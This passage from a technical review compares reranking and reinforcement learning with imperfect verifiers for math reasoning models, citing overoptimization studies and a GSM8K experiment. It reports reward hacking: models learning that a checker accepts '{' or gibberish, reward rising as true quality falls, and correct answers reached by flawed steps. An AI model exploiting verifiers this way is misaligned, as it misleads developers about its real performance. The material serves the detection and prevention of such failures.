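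Final-answer checks also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checks on answers to math problems. More than 99% of the answers the checks accepted were correct, but on average the checks rejected 14% of correct answers, often because of an unexpected format. They rejected a larger share of correct answers when the models were stronger and the problems harder. In the worked group, if the check rejected one of the three correct solutions, that solution would get an advantage of −0.58 instead of +1.29, and the model would learn to avoid it.

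Some tasks have no usable check. DeepSeek-R1's developers left mathematical proofs out of their RL data because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. Lean can check proofs written in a formal language, but proofs in ordinary prose need a learned verifier, which DeepSeek later trained for DeepSeekMath-V2. Writing and open-ended advice also lack a usable check, so DeepSeek-R1's developers used learned reward models for them, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage, because longer training risked teaching the model to exploit them.

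Formal checking can also replace reference answers when none are available. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes the most common answer in each group of the model's samples and checks it once in Lean. Solutions that reach this answer earn a positive reward only if Lean verifies it. The trained model's single-sample accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained with reference answers. The method depends on an accurate translation of each problem into Lean, so it suits mathematics better than most other fields.

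Where a learned judge is unavoidable, its accuracy on a test set can hide weaknesses that a model will learn to exploit during training. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons for preferring one response over another with those of human experts. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini matched the experts' reasons only about half as well as o3 did. In one example, o3-mini favoured an advertisement that claimed to be under 100 characters, but did not check its length. A model trained against such a judge could learn to make the claim without meeting the limit. The researchers trained judges with a reward that multiplies a score for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so a correct verdict with poor reasons scores low.

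### What a learned reward adds when the answer can be checked

A learned model can correct errors in a rule-based check of final answers. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using a small reasoning model to compare answers the rules rejected with the reference answer. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 55.0% with rules alone to 57.3%, and training took about a quarter longer. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the exact gap is uncertain. The gain was larger, at 3.6 points, on general science questions, where the rules miss more correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong learned checker matters most when the training answers are hard to check by rule. All these checkers see the reference answer, which makes their task much easier than judging a solution without one.

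Improving results with information about individual steps has proved harder. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out 1,668 training runs on six small models. In their main step-reward method, they cut each solution at five points, had the model write four continuations from each point, and used the share that reached the right answer to estimate the value of the work so far. They then rewarded each segment with the change in value from its start to its end, in addition to the usual GRPO advantage.

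The table gives the method's lead over ordinary GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percentage points of accuracy on held-out MATH problems.

| What both methods had the same amount of | Lead of step rewards |
|---|---|
| Updates | +1.5 |
| Training time | −7.8 |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 |

The continuations took up 91% of generated tokens, so with the same number of tokens, the step-reward method made 50 updates and ordinary GRPO made 584. With one continuation per cut instead of four, the step-reward method's deficit shrank to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time.

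A trained process verifier would avoid most of this computation, since it scores a step without generating continuations. The comparison at equal updates is therefore more informative for such a verifier, and the gain there was small. The gain disappeared in a separate experiment with a different training setup, where step rewards with a low weight performed within 3 points of ordinary GRPO and those with a high weight lost 12.4 points. The solutions were short, capped at 380 tokens in the main experiments. Step rewards might help more in solutions that run to thousands of tokens, where a single reward at the end gives less information about any one step.

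Other researchers combine a process verifier's score with the final-answer check. A weighted sum of the two can reward a wrong solution more than a correct one. If correctness has a weight of 0.2 and the process score 0.8, a wrong solution with a process score of 0.9 earns 0.72, while a correct one with a process score of 0.3 earns 0.44. *G3PO* (2026) avoids this by putting correctness strictly ahead of the process score, and compares its approach with weighted sums. *ScalePRM* (2025) tests several combinations, including one that gives a weight of 0.8 to the verifier's overall verdict and 0.2 to its step scores.

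For a developer who has a sound final-answer check, the evidence so far favours first making the check more accurate and running more updates. Modest tuning can do about as well as cleverer methods. Singh and colleagues gained 0.8 to 1.7 points by training on problems that the model was predicted to solve about half the time, but ordinary GRPO with twice the learning rate came within half a point of that.

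### Signs of trouble during training

The reward can rise while the model gets worse. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their learned checker, it became more accurate on a fixed test set but worse as a reward. After about 450 training iterations the reward rose sharply, and the scores GPT-4o gave the same model's answers later fell steeply. The model had learned that the checker accepted a single "{" or a stretch of gibberish as a correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar problem with a reward model for helpfulness, where the reward kept rising as performance on Codeforces programming problems dropped.

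To catch this, developers need a second measure that the training does not optimise. Huang and colleagues sampled answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade them. Testing the checker in advance also helps, but it is an imperfect guide. Before fine-tuning, the same checker accepted answers such as "{" in 24% of trials, yet the model never learned to exploit this weakness during training. The researchers suspect that a stronger model would have. A checker that gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning accepted such answers in 0.2% of trials, and its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grading throughout training.

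Final-answer checks can cause milder drift. Singh and colleagues used a check that accepted the last number in a solution if the answer was not boxed, and the models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A stricter check prevented this without lowering accuracy.

Signs of shrinking variety include fewer distinct answers per problem, falling pass@k, or falling entropy, which measures how spread out the model's token choices are. Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding agreement with the majority can reduce variety, because each update strengthens whichever answer is already most common, right or wrong. Entropy can also rise, as it did from 0.21 to 0.58 in the high-weight runs of Singh and colleagues. Greedy accuracy in those runs fell from 25% to 12%, and the KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. A sharp change in entropy in either direction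 is a reason to look at the samples.

Growth in solution length is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions grew much longer as its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and checking and revising its work accounted for part of the growth. But the GRPO formula can also encourage length that doesn't improve accuracy. It averages over each solution's tokens, so each token in a wrong 4,000-token solution gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong 1,000-token solution. The variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* removes this difference by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group instead. Growth is suspicious when held-out accuracy does not rise with it, or when wrong solutions lengthen faster than correct ones.

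Right answers reached by wrong steps are the hardest problem to notice, because trace error can rise even as reward and held-out accuracy improve. The problem is especially likely on multiple-choice questions with few options. DeepSeek-R1's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, so a pure guess earns the full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time, and whatever reasoning came before it is rewarded too. Detecting this requires reading a sample of the solutions with correct answers at several checkpoints, or scoring their steps with a process verifier that was not used in training.

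## How far to push an imperfect verifier

Both reranking and RL can shift a model's answers too far towards high scores if the verifier makes mistakes. The size of the shift depends on the number of samples n in reranking, and on the length of training and the strength β of the KL penalty in RL.

### The pressure behind each setting

Suppose the verifier gives every solution a different score, and let F(y) be the share of the model's samples that score no higher than solution y. Best-of-n returns y when y is among the n samples and the other n − 1 all score lower. It therefore multiplies the probability of y by about

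n · F(y)^(n − 1).

With n = 8, reranking makes the highest-scoring solutions almost 8 times as likely as before and a solution in the middle of the ranking 1/16 as likely. No solution becomes more than n times as likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the returned solutions. For the best of n samples, ln F(y) averages −1/n, so the divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

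This grows slowly, from 1.20 nats (units of the natural logarithm) at n = 8 to 5.9 at n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives conditions under which the formula is exact, including continuous scores without ties. The formula is a good approximation when each output is very unlikely and ties are rare.

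KL-penalised RL also has a known optimum, which is the original distribution times exp(V(y)/β), rescaled to sum to 1. Best-of-n has the same form, because F(y)^(n − 1) equals exp((n − 1) ln F(y)). It is therefore the distribution that RL would converge to if the reward were ln F(y), the logarithm of a solution's rank, and β were 1/(n − 1).

With the raw score as the reward, the two distributions are close only if scores rise with rank roughly as ln F does. They differ most at the top of the ranking, where RL can multiply the probability of a rare solution by any amount if its score is high enough, while best-of-n can multiply it by at most n. Mroueh also bounds the distance between the two for scores in a limited range. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, but it contains a term that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, so it guarantees little when the optimisation is strong.

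### The 30% problem with a perfect verifier

A perfect verifier scores every correct solution 1 and every wrong one 0. Neither method then changes the relative probabilities among correct solutions, so for any single problem and any n above 1, some β gives exactly the same result.

Best-of-8 is right 94% of the time on the problem that the model solves in 30% of tries. The divergence is 0.93 nats, below the bound of 1.20, because the correct solutions all tie. To reach 94%, RL has to raise the odds of a correct answer from 0.43 to 16.3, a factor of 38. RL with penalty weight β multiplies the odds by e^(1/β), so β must be 0.275.

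On other problems, the same two settings give different results.

| Chance per sample | Best-of-8 | RL optimum, β = 0.275 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.999999% | 99.7% |
| 30% | 94% | 94% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 28% |

On the hard problem, best-of-8 can make a correct answer at most 8 times as likely, while RL still multiplies its odds by 38. RL also moves the distribution much further, by 0.70 nats compared with 0.09 for best-of-8. On the easy problem, best-of-8 leaves almost no errors, while RL leaves about three in a thousand because removing them would add more to the penalty than to the reward.

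Ideal training would reach 28%. Real training may fall short because 92% of groups of eight samples contain no correct solution to the hard problem, so GRPO has nothing to learn from in those groups.

### When the verifier accepts wrong solutions

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and the system returns a random accepted solution. On the problem where 30% of samples are correct, 27% of samples are correct and accepted, and 14% are wrong and accepted. An accepted solution is therefore correct with probability 0.27/0.41, or 66%.

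Drawing more samples raises the chance that the verifier accepts a solution, but not the chance that an accepted solution is correct. By Iyengar's formula, accuracy is 58% with four samples, 65% with eight and never more than 66%, while coverage is already 94% at eight. Reducing false acceptances from 20% to 10% would raise the accuracy ceiling to 79%, whereas accepting every correct solution instead of 90% of them would raise it only to 68%.

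RL against the same verifier, with a reward of 1 for acceptance, has the same ceiling if it keeps a KL penalty. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that as the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the RL optimum approaches the original distribution restricted to accepted solutions. On the 30% problem, that again gives 66%, compared with 64% at β = 0.275.

Without the penalty, RL has no such fixed level, because any mixture of accepted solutions earns the full reward of 1. The outcome then depends on which accepted solutions the training happens to reinforce. Even a weak penalty favours the restricted distribution, because it is the closest of these mixtures to the original model, at 0.89 nats. A model that produced only correct accepted solutions would be at least 1.31 nats away, and one that produced only wrong accepted solutions would be at least 1.97 nats away.

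Short, repetitive outputs may have an advantage in policy-gradient training. In the simplest model, with one adjustable number per output, the more common of two accepted outputs becomes even more common relative to the other at every step. A single wrong output that the verifier always accepts can therefore overtake thousands of differently worded correct solutions, even if they are more common in total, as long as each one is rarer. This is consistent with the case where a learned checker kept accepting "{" and that output took over.

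Asking the verifier several times does not reliably raise the ceiling. If its errors were independent between calls, a majority of three calls would accept 97% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and the ceiling would rise from 66% to 80%. But Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. If a majority of three calls instead accepted 95% of correct solutions and 25% of wrong ones, the ceiling would fall to 62%. The ceiling falls whenever the acceptance rate for wrong solutions grows by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. The judges Iyengar analysed met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

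### Why results at small n do not predict results at large n

Most verifiers give a score, which a developer can turn into a verdict by choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of correct solutions accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted at every threshold. Dorner and colleagues proved that for a given question, this curve and the model's success rate p fully determine the accuracy of best-of-n.

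Different parts of the curve matter at different n. With two samples, accuracy is

p² + 2p(1 − p) · AUC,

where AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the verifier scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The first term covers two correct samples and the second covers one of each. The accept-or-reject verifier above has an AUC of 0.85, counting ties as half, so best-of-2 is right 45% of the time.

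With very many samples, only the highest scores matter. Let r be how many times more likely a correct solution is than a wrong one to receive a score at the very top. Accuracy then approaches

rp / (rp + 1 − p).

For p = 0.3, this gives an accuracy of 66% when r is 4.5, as in the example, and 90% when r is 20. If r is 0.5, a wrong solution is more likely than a correct one to get the very highest scores, and accuracy ends at 18%, which is worse than taking a single sample. This can happen even if the verifier has a high AUC, because the top scores make up a tiny part of the curve.

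When answers are either right or wrong, accuracy can fall with n only if the curve is not concave, which happens when some higher-scored answers are less likely to be right than lower-scored ones. Noise in the verifier's scores makes best-of-n accuracy level off rather than decline, unless the verifier also makes confident mistakes.

Dorner and colleagues checked the formulas by sampling and scoring 1,000 responses to each of a few questions. On one GSM8K question, answered by Qwen3-1.7B, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. Across all of GSM8K, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers with few samples and differed only with more. They also proved that results up to any fixed number of samples are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%, unless something else is known about the accuracy curve.

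Their paper also compares best-of-n with sampling until one solution passes a threshold. For concave curves, the threshold method is at least as accurate for the same average number of samples, and the difference disappears as that number grows. The threshold method is harder to run in parallel, and it may need very many samples for some questions.

### When the true score turns down

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the best-known measurements of both methods with a flawed reward model. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and called its score the gold reward. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, using best-of-n or PPO, and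 tracked the gold reward.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the methods, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the RL curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula is less certain because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

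RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Training changes a model's output in many ways that don't affect the reward, and all of these changes add to the divergence. A developer who knows a safe value of n therefore cannot find a safe amount of RL by matching the two divergences.

The methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy reward. At first, RL needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. So even with a flawed reward model, RL could produce better answers than reranking if training stopped near the peak. The prompts were general instructions and the reward measured preference, so the result may not hold for math, where answers are right or wrong.

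Gao and colleagues attribute the curves to two kinds of error. If the proxy is the true reward plus well-behaved random noise, selection partly favors outputs whose noise happens to be high, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy suggests but doesn't fall. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy might have learned to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

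Larger proxies and more training data both made the problem milder. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

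where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Beyond K ≈ ln M, moving further from the original model brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many samples.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. With the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, ln M explained 99.0%, and √M explained only 80.3%. The exact shape is therefore uncertain, but the returns to extra data clearly diminish fast.

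The results were similar for an idealised form of RL, in which the researchers reweighted existing samples by the exponential of their scores. They did not train a model, so the results support the formula for the RL optimum but are not evidence about the path PPO or GRPO would take. The theory also assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, so that a better answer always exists, whereas on a math problem the gain stops once the answer is right.

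### Is best-of-n a good way to use a flawed verifier?

An average error rate can hide the few mistakes that matter most at large n. In the earlier example, the one wrong solution in a thousand that the verifier scores above everything else adds almost nothing to its average error. But best-of-8 returns such a solution 0.8% of the time, best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-8,192 almost always.

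Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this into a bound on regret, which is how far the returned answer's expected true reward falls short of a good comparison policy's. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

C/n + √n · ε,

where ε² is the verifier's mean squared error on the model's own samples. C measures how rarely the model produces the kind of solution wanted, and is 1/p if the aim is any correct solution. The first term falls as n grows, because a good candidate is more likely to turn up. The second rises, because a badly overrated one is too. The n that balances them grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving ε justifies about 1.6 times as many samples.

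Even with the best n, returning the top-scoring solution in general leaves more regret than necessary. Huang, Block and colleagues proposed a rule that instead returns each solution with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. They proved that this rule achieves the best possible regret, up to constants, and that its guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

They tested the rule on GSM8K with solutions from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the model without selection.

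| Reward model | Size | Best-of-8,192 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4B | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2B | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3B | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7B | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 was worse than not selecting. With the two strongest, it did as well as the new, more careful rule. The comparison favours the new rule because the researchers tuned its main setting but kept n fixed at 8,192. According to their theory, the differences are small because best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

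Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that best-of-n is underrated on graded tasks too. The reply, which shares Block as an author with the paper it answers, measures success by win rate, which is how often the returned answer beats a typical one, and verifier error by how often the verifier ranks two answers in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers, so these measures fit practice better than mean squared error does.

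According to both papers, too large an n still does harm. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing many samples and returning a random one from the top-scoring 1/M of them. With M = 8 and 800 samples, the system would pick at random from the top 100. It then returns the one-in-a-thousand mistake at most about 0.8% of the time, however many samples it draws. M plays the role that n plays in best-of-n, but raising n can no longer do damage. However, the system no longer benefits from a verifier that can identify the single best answer. For problems with right or wrong answers, a sensible n matters more than the choice between these rules.

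### Picking a winner and supplying a reward

A verifier that is good enough for reranking may be a poor source of reward, because reranking uses only the highest-scoring solution and RL uses every score. For example, suppose two verifiers score the same four solutions, one of which is correct. Verifier A gives the correct solution 0.9 and the others 0.1. Verifier B gives the correct solution 0.90, one wrong solution 0.88 and the other two 0.10. Best-of-4 returns the correct solution with either verifier, but RL with verifier B would reward one wrong solution almost as much as the correct one.

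Under GRPO, A gives the correct solution an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. B gives the correct solution +1.03 and the overrated wrong one +0.97, so training reinforces both almost equally. Swapping B's top two scores would make reranking pick the wrong solution but would barely change the GRPO update, because reranking depends on which solution scores highest, while RL depends on how well the scores separate correct solutions from wrong ones.

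In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) found that the best way to train a verifier can depend on whether it is used for best-of-n or RL. They trained code verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on lists of two to five programs, of which exactly one passed all its tests. They measured how often a verifier picked the correct program, as a guide to best-of-n, and how well it ordered the whole list by the share of tests passed, as a guide to RL. They call ordering the list "reranking", a word that elsewhere usually means picking the best answer.

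Training verifiers on their own wrong judgments as negative examples helped all sizes about equally at picking the best program, but it helped larger verifiers more at ranking the whole list. On lists where the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests, the most efficient way to train a 14B verifier was DPO for picking the best program and RAFT for ranking the list. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse judgments, while RAFT learns only from good ones.

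Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not use these verifiers to train a code-writing model, so their evidence about RL is indirect. They argue that the outcome of such training depends on too many other factors to isolate the verifier's quality. But the quality of a full ranking is an imperfect substitute, because it gives credit for placing a program that passes 80% of its tests above one that passes 40%, which is irrelevant if only fully correct programs count. The practical lesson for developers is to check a good reranker's score separation on groups of solutions to the same problem before using it as a reward.

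Such checks have to compare solutions within each problem. A verifier can look good on pooled data just by giving high scores to easy problems, which helps neither reranking nor GRPO. Iyengar found that one verifier had an AUC of 0.79 on pooled SWE-bench Verified attempts and 0.75 within individual tasks.

### Setting n and deciding when to stop

For reranking, the most reliable way to choose n is to draw a large pool of samples for each of a few hundred held-out problems, label them, and compute best-of-n accuracy at many values of n by drawing subsets. The same labelled pool can be used for every n and every verifier. It should contain more samples per problem than the largest n being considered, since results at small n don't predict those at large n. It also has to be big enough to reveal rare mistakes, since a pool of 100 problems with eight samples each has a 45% chance of missing an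 error that occurs in one in a thousand samples.

For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, a smaller pilot can be enough, because its two error rates and the spread of problem difficulty determine the whole curve. If the verifier accepts a share s of all samples, accuracy comes within 5% of its ceiling once (1 − s)^n falls below 0.05. In the example with 20% false acceptances, that takes 6 samples on the 30% problem and 13 on a problem with p = 0.01. The ceiling on the harder problem is only 4%, whereas a perfect verifier would have a ceiling of 100% and need 299 samples to come as close to it. Hard problems therefore need many samples, but with a poor verifier, extra samples soon stop helping.

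Iyengar's planning method fits these quantities to a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 labelled samples per task, then chooses the models and the number of samples and verifier calls for a given budget. On new tasks it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell short by at least 2.5 points in at least one case. The method was better at ranking the options than at forecasting their accuracy. When the system returned the top-scoring answer, the method's long-range forecasts were no better than those from ordinary curve fitting.

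For RL, the corresponding decision is which checkpoint to keep. Developers cannot decide this from the reward, so they need true labels on held-out problems, with new labels at every checkpoint. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a one-point drop does not justify stopping training. Developers also need a separate test set to measure the chosen checkpoint's accuracy, because the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck.

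A stronger KL penalty does not replace these measurements. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence from the original model, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Their 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter models reached their highest gold reward at about the same divergence. A trial run on a smaller model may therefore give a first estimate of when to stop, although two model sizes are limited evidence.

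Pushing an imperfect verifier too far is easier to undo with reranking than with reinforcement learning. If n is too large, the system returns some wrong answers that a smaller n would have avoided, but lowering n or replacing the verifier fixes this from the next question on. Training for too long teaches the model itself to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts, and it does this even when it answers with a single sample and no verifier. Correcting the verifier afterwards does not change the model's weights, so the developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint or train again. Saving checkpoints often is therefore worthwhile whenever the reward comes from a learned verifier.

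## One verifier used both ways on the same problems

Few experiments compare reranking and RL using the same verifier, starting model and test problems. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early one in 2022. Its error rates are now out of date. Their best system got 12.7% of GSM8K's test problems wrong, while *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model with a tenth of the parameters got only 4.4% wrong with one greedy answer per problem. The experiment is still useful for comparing the methods because it tested the model without either method, with each one alone, and with both together.

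### How the experiment worked

The generator was a pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters, used in two versions. The few-shot version had five worked examples in its prompt and no extra training. For the SFT version, the researchers fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to 7,118 problems, making slightly more than two passes through them.

For each version, they sampled 96 solutions per training problem and trained an outcome verifier on those solutions. They started the process verifier as a copy of the outcome verifier, then trained it on the human step labels. They used the process verifier only with the SFT version.

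The RL runs used up to five rounds of expert iteration and chose the solutions to train on in one of three ways. Final-answer RL kept solutions that reached the known answer. Outcome-verifier RL kept the highest-scoring of 96 solutions to each problem. Process-verifier RL built each solution one step at a time, sampling 96 candidates for each step and continuing from the one with the highest score.

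Each model was tested with greedy decoding and with majority and score-weighted votes, each over 96 samples. After a weighted vote, the system returned the highest-scoring solution that reached the winning answer. For the SFT model, weighted voting was about one point better than returning the top-scoring solution overall.

### Two very different gains from the same training

The table gives the percentage of the 1,319 test problems that each system got wrong. The weighting used the process verifier in the last row and an outcome verifier in the others.

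| Starting model | Reward used in RL | Greedy | Majority of 96 | Verifier-weighted, 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | None (no RL) | 54.3 | 41.4 | 27.8 |
| Few-shot | Answer check | 36.4 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| Few-shot | Outcome verifier | 31.5 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| SFT | None (no RL) | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.8 |
| SFT | Answer check | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| SFT | Outcome verifier | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| SFT | Process verifier | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

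The paper's table of decoding methods lists 14.1% for the reranked SFT model. In the main results, that figure is for the process verifier and the outcome verifier's figure is 14.8%, so 14.8% is the right baseline for outcome-verifier RL.

The SFT model had an error rate of 41.1% with greedy decoding. RL alone lowered this to 31.2%, reranking alone to 14.8%, and the two together to 12.7%. The same RL run removed 9.9 points of error when the model answered once, 4.5 points under majority voting, and only 2.1 points under reranking, so a developer who already planned to rerank would have gained little from it.

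RL helped the few-shot model much more. It cut that model's error from 27.8% to 13.8% with reranking, and by 42% with greedy answers. It also made up for most of the missing fine-tuning. After outcome-verifier RL, the few-shot model's error was within 1.1 points of the fine-tuned model's with both reranking and greedy answers, although it had started from five worked examples rather than thousands.

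Majority voting alone accounted for 18.8 of the 26.3 points that reranking cut from the SFT model's greedy error, so only part of the gain is due to the verifier. When both systems drew 96 samples, the verifier still helped more at test time than as a reward. The SFT model with verifier-weighted voting got 14.8% of the problems wrong, while the model trained with the verifier as its reward got 17.8% wrong with a plain majority vote.

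Uesato and colleagues note the same pattern in the earlier WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web. Reranking clearly improved on SFT, and RL added almost nothing on top of reranking.

Reranking also gives the system a score for deciding when not to answer. With the process verifier, the SFT model's error fell from 14.1% to 2.7% when it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores. An RL-trained model that answers without a verifier does not have this score.

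### Right answers with wrong steps

To measure trace error, annotators checked 200 solutions from each system, all with correct final answers. Two people rated each solution. In the table, the low end of each range includes only solutions in which both raters found an error, and the high end includes those in which at least one did.

| Model | How it chose among 96 samples | Trace error | Range |
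|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Majority | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| SFT + final-answer RL | Majority | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |
| SFT | Outcome verifier | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| SFT + outcome-verifier RL | Outcome verifier | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | Outcome verifier | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Few-shot + outcome-verifier RL | Outcome verifier | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |

Reranking accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the SFT model with majority voting. The further drop from 4.4% to 3.4% with RL is a difference of two solutions in 200, far smaller than the disagreement between raters. The raters gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions, but much of that agreement would have occurred by chance because most solutions were sound.

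The choice of reward mattered more for the few-shot model. With the same kind of reranking, trace error was 12.4% after final-answer RL and 5.5% after outcome-verifier RL. That gap is about 2.4 standard errors, though the raters' ranges overlap.

The researchers measured trace error in the verifier-trained models only after reranking, so how often these models reason badly without it is unknown. A developer would need to know this before using RL to avoid the extra computation of reranking.

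### Why a learned reward beat the answer check

Outcome-verifier RL gave lower error than final-answer RL from both starting points and under all three ways of answering. This is surprising because the verifier had learned to predict what the answer check measures directly.

Uesato and colleagues found a possible explanation by comparing the outcome verifier's judgments with two sets of labels on 913 steps. The verifier had been trained to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, but its judgments matched labels of that kind only 77% of the time, compared with 85% for labels of whether the steps so far were correct. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. If so, the verifier favoured solutions with correct reasoning as well as correct answers.

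Part of that gap could have a simpler cause, which is that the verifier can't predict later mistakes when it scores an early step. A correct first step in a solution that later goes wrong has a positive step label but a negative outcome label. But the researchers found similar results on last steps alone, where the verifier has the whole solution as input. On last steps, the two labels differ only when wrong steps lead to a right answer, so the verifier seems to have given some of those solutions lower scores.

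One such solution came from a model trained with final-answer RL. The problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12. The answer is right, so the solution gets full marks when only the answer is checked.

The two kinds of RL also differed in how strictly they selected training solutions. Starting from the SFT model, final-answer RL trained on one randomly chosen correct solution per problem, while outcome-verifier RL trained on the best-scoring of 96. When all 96 solutions were wrong, final-answer RL had nothing to train on for that problem, but outcome-verifier RL still used the top-scoring one. Training on the top-scoring correct solution would have helped to separate these effects.

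### How much the numbers can support

RL clearly improves greedy accuracy. The 9.9-point gain is more than five standard errors, given 1,319 test problems and treating the two sets of results as independent. The 2.1-point gain after reranking is only about 1.6 standard errors.

Both systems answered the same problems, so a paired test would be more sensitive. The reranked SFT model made about 195 errors and the model with RL and reranking about 168. This difference would be significant at the 5% level if both models got at least 80 or so of the same problems wrong. They probably did, but confirming this would require the per-problem results.

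The choice of training round could account for part of the gain. The researchers kept the round with the lowest error on the test set out of five, measured with reranking where a verifier was available. If all five rounds were equally good and their errors were independent, this selection would lower the measured error by about 1.1 points, half of the gain. The real bias is probably smaller, because successive models tend to fail on the same problems.

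Differences in verifier training also complicate the comparison between the two starting points. In the few-shot runs, the researchers retrained the verifier after every round, so some of the 14-point gain under reranking may come from a better verifier. In the SFT runs, they kept the original verifier because retraining had not helped in preliminary trials. That verifier had learned from the SFT model's solutions and may have been less accurate on the RL-trained model's, which would understate the benefit of combining RL with reranking. Greedy decoding uses no verifier at test time, and there too RL helped the few-shot model more, by 22.8 points against 9.9 for the SFT model.

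The comparison of RL alone with reranking alone, at 31.2% and 14.8%, also sets one sample against 96.

The main results come from one dataset of easy problems. The researchers also tested some of the systems, without further training, on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH. On these problems, the outcome verifier's lead over majority voting for the SFT model fell to 2.2 points, from 7.5 on the main dataset, and the process verifier had no lead. RL against the outcome verifier still lowered the error under majority voting by 3 to 4 points, depending on which of two figures in the paper is right. All these differences are under two standard errors, but they suggest that the advantage of reranking may depend on test questions resembling the verifier's training data.

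### An agent that gained from both

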